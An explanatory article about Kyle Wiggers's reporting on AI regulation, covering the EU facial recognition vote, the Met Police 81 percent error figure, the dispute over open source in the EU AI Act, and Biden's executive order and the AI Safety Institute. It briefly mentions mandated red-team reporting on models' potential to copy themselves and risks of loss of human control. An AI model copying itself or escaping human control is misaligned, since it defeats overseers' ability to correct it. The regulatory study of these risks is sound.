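# Kyle Wiggers's reporting on AI regulation

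## Kyle Wiggers and his VentureBeat reporting on AI rules, 2021–2022

Kyle Wiggers is a journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the American technology news sites VentureBeat and then TechCrunch while governments were writing their first broad rules for it. He had earlier worked at Digital Trends, XDA Developers and Fatherly. Roush's *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch* (2022) reports that he left VentureBeat as a senior staff writer and started at TechCrunch on March 28, 2022. He became TechCrunch's AI editor three years later, according to Roush's *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch* (2025), and held the post for about three months. Roush's *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch* (2025) reports that in June 2025 he was about to take a communications job.

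At VentureBeat, Wiggers wrote instalments of AI Weekly, a newsletter column that gave background and some opinion on an item from the week's news. Four of them, from 2021 and January 2022, combine reporting and argument about attempts to regulate AI. They rely on a few legal ideas that a newcomer needs to understand first.

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, and bans the most harmful. A spam filter might face no requirements, while a program that screens job applicants needs testing and paperwork, and a government may not use a machine to score its citizens. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, follows this pattern. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide which uses are risky. Some later laws instead use a threshold based on a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations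 used to train it. This is appealing because a developer can count those operations before anyone knows how customers will use the product, but the count is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

The form of a rule matters as much as its content. An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. A law binds until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. A non-binding resolution is weaker than either because it records what a body wants without obliging anyone outside that body to act. The European Parliament passes many of these, partly because the Commission, not Parliament, introduces legislation, as Gizmodo's *Europe Wants to Ban Facial Recognition* explained. After such a resolution, the Commission has three months to propose a law, say that it will, or explain why not,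 according to *European Parliament Votes in Favor of Banning the Use of Facial Recognition* (2021), by lawyers at Inside Privacy.

### Parliament's vote on facial recognition

VentureBeat ran Wiggers's column "EU facial recognition ban highlights need for U.S. legislation" on October 8, 2021, according to Monitaur's *Article Summary*. The column concerns a resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), that the European Parliament had adopted two days earlier. The vote was 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

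Wiggers correctly reported that the resolution was non-binding. He wrote that it called for a ban on police use of facial recognition in public places and a moratorium on predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. He also described an exception allowing remote biometric identification to fight "serious" crime such as kidnapping and terrorism.

The adopted text matches this only in part. Parliament asked for a moratorium on police facial recognition systems that identify people, except when used to identify victims of crime. The moratorium would last until the technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, results were free of bias, there were strict legal safeguards with democratic oversight, and empirical evidence showed that the technology was necessary and proportionate. Separately, Parliament asked the Commission to ban any police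 processing of biometric data "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". "Ban" is a fair word for this second request but too strong for the moratorium. Many people used it, including the lawyers at Inside Privacy. Petar Vitanov, the Bulgarian member who steered the text through Parliament, called it a moratorium in the statement on CDE Almería's *Use of artificial intelligence by the police*.

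Members of the European Parliament opposed outright the use of AI to predict which individuals or groups are likely to offend. Wiggers wrongly reported that they had asked for a pause on this kind of predictive policing.

The exception for serious crime is the more consequential mistake, because the resolution contains no such exception. It comes from the Commission's draft AI Act. A Politico report, quoted by Slashdot in *European Parliament Calls For a Ban On Facial Recognition*, describes the Commission's bill in nearly the same words that Wiggers applied to the resolution. Biometric Update's *European data protection regulator argues biometric surveillance restrictions not strong enough* also places the terrorism exception in the Commission's proposal. Wiggers most likely confused the two documents, which cover overlapping subjects. Readers of the column would have thought that Parliament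 accepted the exception, when several of its negotiators wanted a blanket ban.

Most of the column, though, is about the United States. Wiggers contrasted the vote with a Government Accountability Office report that said ten federal agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, planned to expand their use of facial recognition between 2020 and 2023, with as many as 17 systems. He then reviewed evidence that the technology makes more mistakes with some people than with others. He cited Gender Shades, a project that tested commercial face-analysis products, and a Georgetown Law report on police who fed the software composite sketches and photographs of celebrities who looked like their suspects. He wrote that American police had wrongfully arrested at least three people, all Black men, after poor matches. In Detroit, by his account, police ran more than 100 searches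 in 2020 and made more than 80 arrests where the software had offered a possible match.

The wrongful arrests bear directly on the issue, but the Gartner poll of government workers is weaker evidence. Wiggers cited the poll as a sign that public employees are suspicious of technologies like facial recognition, but respondents were asked whether AI helps people do their jobs better, and 53 percent of those who had used it said yes. He also wrote that the company Clearview AI had scraped 10 billion "mugshots" from the web. Parliament's figure was more than three billion, and its members were describing pictures from social networks, not mugshots.

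Wiggers reported that cities and states had acted on their own because there was no federal law. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, barred their police from using facial recognition. Illinois required companies to get consent before collecting biometric information, and New York suspended biometric identification in schools until 2022. He also listed a Maine ballot initiative against the use of facial recognition by police and city agencies, and noted that Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had placed moratoriums on their own sales of the technology.

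All of that is reporting, much of it second-hand, but Wiggers makes an argument through his framing and conclusion. He presented the European vote as a rebuke to Washington and concluded that "more comprehensive guidelines will be needed" for facial recognition in the public sector. He did not say what the guidelines should contain, and nobody in the column argues the police's side. The members of the European Parliament gave that side some room, noting that officers use face matching to find victims of trafficking and child abuse. Wiggers also overstated the contrast between Europe and the United States, since the members based their opposition to predictive policing partly on American experience. They cited police in New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had told a visiting delegation in February 2020 that they had dropped it as ineffective and discriminatory.

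Wiggers also correctly predicted that federal remedies proposed by senators including Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden would stall. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on facial recognition, while CEPA's *How Safe Is Your Face* counts eighteen states with their own rules.

### The 81 percent figure

One sentence in Wiggers's October column contains a common mistake. Citing a University of Essex study, he wrote that the facial recognition technology London's Metropolitan Police used in 2019 was 81% inaccurate, "mistakenly targeting four out of five innocent people as wanted suspects".

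For the study, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), Fussey and Murray watched six trial deployments between June 2018 and February 2019. In each one, cameras scanned the faces of passers-by and a computer compared them with a watchlist of people the police were looking for. When the computer found a possible match, it alerted officers in a control room. If they judged the match credible, they told colleagues on the street to stop the person and check who it was.

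Of the 42 alerts analysed, officers rejected 16 on sight. They tried to act on the other 26, but lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22. Of those 22, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one. Eight is 19 percent of 42, and the widely quoted 81 percent is the remainder.

The 81 percent figure is the share of the 42 alerts that nobody confirmed as correct. It includes 20 alerts that nobody checked, of which 16 were rejected and four were for people who disappeared. If all 20 were false matches, the computer was wrong 34 times, or 81 percent of the time; if all were true matches, it was wrong 14 times, or 33 percent. The true error rate is somewhere between, probably nearer 81 percent, since some of the rejected matches had the wrong age or sex. Fussey and Murray warned in a footnote against treating the eight confirmed matches as the only correct ones. Among people whom officers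 stopped, the error rate was 64 percent. Reviewers of a similar trial in South Wales counted as false only the alerts that officers rejected, a method that would give 38 percent here.

The second half of Wiggers's sentence contains a different error. Even if 81 percent of alerts were false, it would not follow that the system flagged four out of five innocent people, because the 81 percent is a share of alerts rather than of all the innocent people who walked past, a far larger group.

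In a later deployment, at Oxford Circus in February 2020, cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, seven of them false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023). The false alerts were 87.5 percent of all alerts, but equivalent to only 0.08 percent of the faces scanned. If the system had really flagged four out of five innocent people, officers would have had nearly 6,900 alerts to deal with that day.

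Both numbers are correct. They differ because the share of false alerts depends heavily on how many wanted people walk by, and hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist. If the same cameras had made the same seven mistakes but picked out 21 wanted people instead of one, the share of false alerts would have dropped from 87.5 percent to 25 percent (seven out of 28), while an innocent passer-by's chance of setting off an alert would have stayed the same. In the preamble to the resolution that Wiggers was writing about, the members wrote that even with a small false positive rate, false alerts can outnumber correct ones "by far".

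The police prefer to report false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. Big Brother Watch argues that this makes the technology look much better than it is, since a deployment that scanned 100,000 people and produced 17 false alerts and no true ones would still show an error rate of 0.017 percent. Fussey and Murray declined to say which measure should be used. An officer deciding whether to stop someone should care about the share of alerts that are false, while a commuter worried about being stopped by mistake should care about false alerts as a share of faces scanned.

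ABC News had already published the 81 percent figure when the study came out, in Davies's *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* (2019). Davies described it as the share of flagged suspects who were innocent, which overstates what the study's authors could confirm but at least refers to the right group. Like Wiggers, Davies also wrote that Scotland Yard commissioned the study. The authors describe it as independent and externally funded, although the police cooperated.

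The figure is also dated. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces, and 962 arrests, between September 2024 and September 2025. If arrests are a rough count of correct alerts, about one alert in a hundred was wrong. These are the force's own numbers, and concerns about bias remain. Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, but a court has since ruled that the force's current policy complies with human rights law, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of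 Live Facial Recognition*.

### The United Nations and the outlook for 2022

In another 2021 VentureBeat column, Wiggers covered a broader demand from Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. She had called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights until adequate safeguards existed, and for a ban on any system that could not comply with human rights law. Her examples of what was at stake were who gets public services, who gets a chance at a job, and what people see online.

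Wiggers immediately pointed out that nobody had agreed on what counts as risky, which is the difficulty with this and all risk-based regulation. Businesses commenting on the draft AI Act thought it went too far, while human rights groups thought it did not go far enough. He added that DeepMind and OpenAI were working on general-purpose systems that "defy conventional labels". This was a good observation for 2021, because rules that sort AI by its use are hard to apply to a model that has no single use. He did not develop the point, and went on to summarize the advice in the UN's accompanying report that AI development be non-discriminatory and accountable. He then turned to a machine learning conference that was inviting blog posts.

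The VentureBeat column on UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, contains more of Wiggers's own judgment. UNESCO's 193 member countries had approved recommendations on the ethics of AI, covering privacy, transparency, education, labour and the environment. Wiggers wrote that they "explicitly ban" social scoring and mass surveillance, but noted in the next paragraph that the policy was nonbinding, so the ban is closer to a request. He recognized this problem in the case of China, which had signed. He thought China was unlikely to change course, given its stated aim of watching all public spaces, and he cited contracts from the city of Zhoukou, where officials spent as much on surveillance as on education.

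The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time, so Wiggers turned again to state and local action. He reported that by July, legislators had introduced facial recognition bans in at least 16 states. California had passed a law requiring warehouses to disclose the algorithms they use to track workers, and a New York City bill would forbid AI hiring tools without a bias audit. He thought regulation built on accountability and transparency "could go a long way toward restoring trust" in AI. He cited a KPMG survey in which over a third of people in five countries were unwilling to trust AI systems, and listed past failures, from racist recidivism scores to wrong school grades. This is evidence of distrust, but the survey results he reported do not show whether regulation would reduce it.

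By January 2022, Wiggers was forecasting AI regulation. In VentureBeat (2022), he began with a self-driving John Deere tractor and the worry that automation would replace people in routine work and that farmers would come to depend on one company's software. He then described the measures governments were preparing, which varied considerably in force. China was detailing requirements for the algorithms that recommend products and videos. Britain had a transparency standard that recommended, but did not require, that public bodies explain their use of AI. The White House had draft guidance for agencies on whether and how to regulate AI, and a government think tank in India had proposed an oversight board.

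The consultancy Deloitte predicted that systematic AI regulation would be discussed more in 2022 and enacted in 2023 or beyond. Wiggers called it "a safe bet" that more rules were coming and would affect how people use AI. Deloitte's prediction was cautious and unlikely to be wrong, and the EU did not finish its AI Act until 2024. Wiggers was more specific about the obstacles, writing that AI systems are hard to audit, that nobody can guarantee training data is "free of errors and complete", as the draft Act would have required, and that countries might pass contradictory rules.

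None of the four columns discusses training compute or catastrophic risk, in the sense of mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI. The word "catastrophic" appears once, in a quotation from Bachelet about the effects of using AI without regard for human rights. Wiggers wrote about harms to particular people, mostly from systems already in use: a wrongful arrest, a biased hiring tool, a camera that follows someone down the street, a job lost to a machine. The documents he covered had much the same priorities, though the preamble to Parliament's resolution does demand that AI systems be designed so that a human operator can always shut them down. Wiggers did not mention this demand, and there was little reason to in a text about policing.

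## The EU AI Act and the dispute over open-source AI

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed on April 21, 2021, would regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the draft, describes how it sorted those uses by risk. The Commission wanted to ban uses that clearly threaten people's safety, livelihoods or rights, such as talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. It classed other uses as high-risk, including software that scores exams, assists in surgery or weighs evidence for the police. Companies could sell these systems if they met requirements on data, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, while most AI would face no new rules.

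As Wiggers had noticed in 2021, a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, does not fit this scheme well. The same language model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the ranking is high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, a developer could release such a model without taking on high-risk duties. A company that later built a hiring tool on it would have to meet those duties, though it might know very little about how the developer had trained the model.

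The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, tried to move some of that work back to the developer. On May 13, 2022, France, which then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). It would have required developers of general-purpose systems that anyone might use for a high-risk purpose to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation for ten years and help the companies that built on the systems. The definition covered general-purpose systems however they reached the market, "including as open source software".

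Those five words started the dispute. Open-source developers publish their work for anyone to use, change and pass on, usually without charge. An article in an earlier Council draft, which France deleted, had also mentioned open source, but to the opposite effect. Under that article, releasing a general-purpose system created no duties by itself, and whoever applied it to a regulated purpose became responsible.

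### Engler's warning and Wiggers's article

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Washington think tank Brookings, criticized the change in a 2022 Brookings article, *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*. He thought it would expose open-source developers to liability because national regulators might read the law strictly, and a company whose product had caused a disaster might try to shift the blame by suing the underlying model's developers. Developers who earn nothing from a model have little reason to take such risks, so they would stop releasing models. Large technology companies would then have more control over AI, and outside researchers would have fewer models in which to study bias or reliability. His best example of what Europe stood to lose was Bloom, a language model that more than 900 researchers had built using a French government supercomputer.

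Engler also thought the rule would achieve little, because the Act would cover an open-source model anyway once somebody used it in hiring or in a dangerous product. He dismissed the Council draft's exemption for models used only in research, because open-source developers want people to use what they make. He dismissed another for developers who ruled out high-risk uses and prevented misuse, because nobody can prevent misuse after publishing a model.

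The French text is slightly milder than Engler's account. Developers had to exclude high-risk uses in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if they had good reason to expect misuse. They also had to act on misuse when they learned of it. Engler also left out a third exemption, which spared micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from all the duties for general-purpose AI. It would have protected many small companies, but a loose group of volunteers may not count as an enterprise.

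Wiggers reported on the argument at TechCrunch on September 6, 2022, in "The EU's AI Act could have a chilling effect on open source efforts", whose headline also attributed the warning to experts. Schranz's master's thesis, *Open-Source AI and the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), credits the article to him. According to ETCentric's *EU's AI Act Could Present Dangers for Open-Source Coders* (2022), he relayed Engler's lawsuit scenario and added the recent case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released with a licence prohibiting certain content, and people were soon using it to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The example supports Engler's point that developers cannot control a model after release, but it is also a reason to want some rules before release.

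Schranz classified the article as neutral because Wiggers quoted people on both sides. Oren Etzioni, head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, said open-source developers should not carry the same burden as companies selling software. Mike Cook, an AI researcher, thought it "perfectly fine" to regulate open-source AI "a little more heavily" than needed. ETCentric made the article look like advocacy by attributing Etzioni's sentence to TechCrunch itself.

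### The replies

A week later, members of a mailing list at W3C, the standards body for the web, discussed a similar item in The Register. Berezovskyi (2022) objected that Brookings was just a think tank, and not a European one, that Engler was not a lawyer, and that nothing in the Commission's proposal hinted at regulating open source. He had searched the proposal for "open", "free" and "publicly".

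He had searched the Commission's proposal, but Engler was criticising the Council's amendments. Engler had written that the Commission's version would have applied to general-purpose models only once someone put them to a regulated use. Even so, he should have found a relevant passage in the Commission's text. Schranz quotes its definition of supplying an AI system, which covers commercial activity "whether in return for payment or free of charge". An open-source developer of a high-risk system could therefore fall under the original proposal too.

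Berezovskyi argues more convincingly that open-source licences disclaim liability, and that nobody expects the developers of GCC, a free compiler used to build other software, to pay when a bug in it makes a safety-critical machine fail. Bolleman (2022) conceded on the same list that a lawsuit could be painful, but thought that developers already risked baseless suits and that the Act would hardly increase that risk. These points weaken Engler's lawsuit scenario but do not address his concern about regulators, since a licence cannot waive a duty that the law imposes.

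The linguist Emily Bender had a stronger objection, which appears in VentureBeat's *EU AI Act’s possible open source regulation sparks Twitter debate*, published after Wiggers had left the site. She pointed out that only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. If the law applies only once someone uses a model in a risky way, it may be too late to find out what data it was trained on. She also asked who would be responsible when private individuals download a model and flood websites with toxic content. Engler replied that a well-documented model is no safer in malicious hands, and that developers could release their models outside the EU. He is probably right about malicious users, but documentation would still help a well-meaning company that needs information only the developer has.

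The two sides also disagreed about who would gain from an exemption. Engler and the open-source groups said that rules on models would entrench large technology companies. But Google and Microsoft were lobbying against rules on general-purpose AI, according to Schranz, and Engler's preferred solution, to regulate only uses, would have spared their closed models too. (Google gives Brookings unrestricted funding, which the think tank says did not influence his article.) The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, urged its members not to sign an industry letter against the rules. It argued that if the large companies were exempt, small firms using their models would still have to comply. The research institute AI Now doubted that openness helped small developers much, because only companies with extensive resources could copy and run models of this size.

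### What the law says about open source

In September 2022, Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed exempting open-source AI from the Act until somebody charged for it or for technical support. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, according to Pingen (2023), in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, but kept open source in its definition of general-purpose AI. Open Future's *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems* criticised the Council for ignoring the possible chilling effect and the committee for failing to balance that concern against oversight of high-risk uses. Open Future preferred an idea from Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, to exempt non-commercial open-source models if their developers publish the information other companies need to comply.

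In June 2023 the full Parliament voted to exempt open-source components but not foundation models, its term for large general-purpose models. That summer GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, joined the research group EleutherAI and others in responding with a policy paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which cites Engler. Their main worry, as GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* explains, was that the Act would treat projects early in the supply chain like finished commercial products. OpenUK's *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source* (2023) reports that they asked for clearer definitions of AI components, a statement that hobbyists and researchers do not profit from open-source code, and permission to test AI in real-world conditions.

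Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024. Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban, or do something that requires disclosure, such as chatting with people or generating images. This is close to what Engler wanted, because the duties depend on what a system is for.

The rules for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter and apply when a developer puts a model on the EU market, however it is later used. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from the documentation requirement if they publish the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and information about its architecture and use. They must still adopt a copyright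 policy and publish the summary.

The documentation exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California legislators also used this type of threshold in SB 1047. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk, including open-source models, must evaluate them, test how people could abuse them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

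A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. Bloom, the model that Engler most wanted to protect, had 176 billion parameters and trained on about 366 billion tokens. That gives roughly 3.9 × 10^23 operations, or 4 percent of the threshold, so Bloom would have avoided the heaviest duties. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameters anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

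Engler's reading of the Council's draft was mostly right, but his prediction has not come true so far. Legislators removed most of what he objected to for ordinary open-source models, although they rejected his principle that the law should regulate only uses. Open models are still widely available. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* describes thousands of freely circulating variants without their safety features, and argues that open models need their own rules because nobody can recall them after release. However, Chinese developers dominate the field, so the supply of models is weak evidence of whether Europeans have held back. It is also early to judge, since the EU could not fine model developers until August 2026. EuroProspects, by contrast, questions whether regulators can enforce the open-source rules at all.

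### Bans, delays and the dates now in force

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its first bans applied from February 2, 2025, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight practices banned from that date, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition at work and the indiscriminate scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The list also includes two subjects of Parliament's 2021 resolution, predicting individual crimes and live facial recognition by police in public, though the law allows exceptions.

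Wiggers appears to have reported this step too. ronjor (2025) posted the headline *AI systems with ‘unacceptable risk’ are now banned in the EU* on a security forum with Wiggers's name and the date February 2, 2025, but did not name the publication or reproduce any of the article. That headline is correct. SiliconANGLE's *The EU is now enforcing the AI Act, banning high-risk AI systems* (2025) is wrong about high-risk systems, which are legal if they meet the Act's requirements. The EU was also not ready to enforce the bans. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, whichever is more, but the Act's chapter on penalties did not apply until August 2025.

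The duties on general-purpose models started on August 2, 2025, again without fines. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing them a year later, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must now address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. Industry was also asking for more time. On May 7, 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028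 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the other main changes. AI built into machinery moves to the EU's machinery rules, and a safety component no longer counts as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. Developers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in more kinds of systems. The AI Office gains a role in overseeing AI built on general-purpose models. None of the changes on the firm's list affects the open-source exemptions.

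Parliament approved the amendments on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the resulting regulation July 8. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives July 27 as the day it took effect. That was six days before the original high-risk deadline.

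| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models; penalties, except fines for the developers of those models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure by chatbots and labels on deepfakes; enforcement of all rules already in application |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of generators sold before August 2026 |
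| August 2, 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme, in each member state |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and exam scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The ban that took effect on December 2, 2026 concerns the kind of abuse Wiggers described in 2022, when people used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic deepfakes. The open-source exemption does not cover banned practices, so someone who publishes a free "nudifying" app is as liable as a company that sells one.

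## Biden's executive order and the US AI Safety Institute

Wiggers predicted in 2021 that senators' proposals on facial recognition would stall. Congress had still passed no broad law on AI when, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. According to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue machine threatens the world had added to Biden's worries. His deputy chief of staff said he had watched it.

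Most of the order gave instructions to the government itself. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) counts 150 distinct actions that federal agencies had to take, on subjects including workers, civil rights, privacy and competition. Only some of these actions would lead to binding obligations for developers.

### The duty to report

The order's best-known obligation is in section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are powerful general-purpose models that people could use for good or harm, for example to discover a drug or design a weapon.

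Companies had to report what they were training or planned to train, how they protected that work from intruders, who held the model's parameters, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of it. NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's potential to copy itself.

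The duty covered models whose training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, a figure that California's SB 1047 later drew on. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer, but the government would know which machines could produce a reportable model within weeks.

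The American threshold was ten times the EU's, and the duty it triggered was aimed mainly at the next generation of models. Llama 3.1 405B was well over the EU threshold but used only about 38 percent of the compute that would have triggered the American duty. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, said in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, that most models then on the market had used up to about 10^25 operations.

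Biden needed a statute to compel private companies, so he used the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes it as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defense. Large AI companies had already told the administration that they welcomed outside oversight, and Biden used the Act to make some of that oversight mandatory.

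Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) describes the duty as sharing safety test results before a model's public release. That is a fair summary for a news story, but section 4.2 does not mention release. It required companies to report "on an ongoing basis" once they showed that they intended to build such a model, so it also covered models they never released.

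### Praise and criticism

In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 69 percent of voters supported the order and 15 percent opposed it. Even among Republicans, 64 percent supported it. Few respondents are likely to have read the order, so the poll is better evidence that voters want some action on AI than that they support these particular rules. Civil rights groups liked the provisions on discrimination, though the American Civil Liberties Union was concerned about those on policing and national security. Don Beyer, a Democrat who led the House AI Caucus, called the order comprehensive but said that Congress still had to legislate.

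Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, dismissed the draft as "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures", and the Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups also strongly criticised it. Yet the order was light by European standards. It did not require a licence to build a powerful model, ban any high-risk use, or make developers disclose their training data. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly, said the order did little to regulate AI development apart from the reporting duty.

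The compute threshold had a more technical weakness. Kelly pointed out that some smaller models were outperforming larger ones on scientific tests, and said her institute would consider models' abilities as well as their size. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that developers can also make a model more capable by using more compute when it answers a question, which existing thresholds do not count. Cloud companies could report unusually heavy use of a model, but they would then have to find out what their customers were doing, which is far more intrusive than counting the operations in a training run.

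### What the institute could do

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) says the order prompted its creation, although the order's sections on testing assign the work to NIST without naming an institute. Kelly, who had worked on the order at the White House, became director in February 2024.

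In the CSIS interview, Kelly described three tasks for the institute: testing advanced models before release, writing guidance for developers, and doing research. Governments do not usually give all three to one office. Kelly said they were combined because nobody yet knew why models produce some of their outputs or which safeguards work best, so the tests and the guidance would both depend on new research. The institute's head of safety, Paul Christiano, had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. A consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organizations advised the institute.

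In late July 2024, at the executive order's 270-day deadline, NIST published final guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and developing it securely. The AI Safety Institute also released draft guidance on preventing deliberate misuse of powerful models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and gave the public 45 days to comment.

None of this was compulsory. Allen suggested that customers could press developers to follow the guidance. For example, before buying a model, a bank's chief technology officer might ask Google or Microsoft whether it had followed the recommendations. Kelly agreed. This could work for risks to the bank itself, such as a security flaw. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a bank loses nothing directly if somebody else uses the same model to make one.

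Testing also depended on developers' goodwill. Kelly said that all the leading developers had agreed to work with the institute on tests before release, through voluntary commitments to the White House and a G7 code of conduct. At the time of the interview, the institute had not started those tests but expected to do so later that year. In April 2024, many companies had still not given government testers early access to their most advanced models, and the institute had no legal means of hurrying them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures.

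The institute also had little money. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer announced $10 million for it in March 2024, while Allen put the budget of its British counterpart at £50 million a year, or about $65 million. The Biden administration asked for more, but congressional appropriators made cuts instead.

The compulsory reports went to a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had the authority to use the Defense Production Act. Kelly said that agencies had met every deadline in the order, but that nine months after Biden signed it, the bureau had not finalized its reporting regulations. The government kept the reports confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether officials learned anything new from them.

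### What ended in January 2025

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. He did so through "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other measures, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Wiggers worked at TechCrunch throughout the fifteen months Biden's order was in force, but no independent account confirms that he wrote the site's report on the revocation or describes his coverage of the order.

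IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the duty to give the government safety test results ended that day, as did work on rules that agencies had proposed but not finished. But agencies had already completed much of the research and many of the reports and recommendations that Biden had requested, including NIST's documents from July 2024. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that this completed work would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, never depended on the order and remains in effect, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

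On January 23 Trump signed another order, 14179, directing agencies to review everything they had already done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American AI. The order also called for an action plan, which the White House published that July. The plan assigned many tasks to federal agencies but placed no binding obligations on developers.

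People who had worked on AI policy disagreed about how much would change. Cameron Kerry of Brookings noted that much of Biden's order resembled Trump's first-term orders on AI, and he doubted that the new administration would want advanced models to reach China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science adviser, expected companies to pause their safety measures. He said the industry had long argued that it could adopt good practices voluntarily, and that the country was now in "a live experiment to see if this is true".

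### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would still evaluate commercial models for security risks, but it would also promote American innovation and oppose foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

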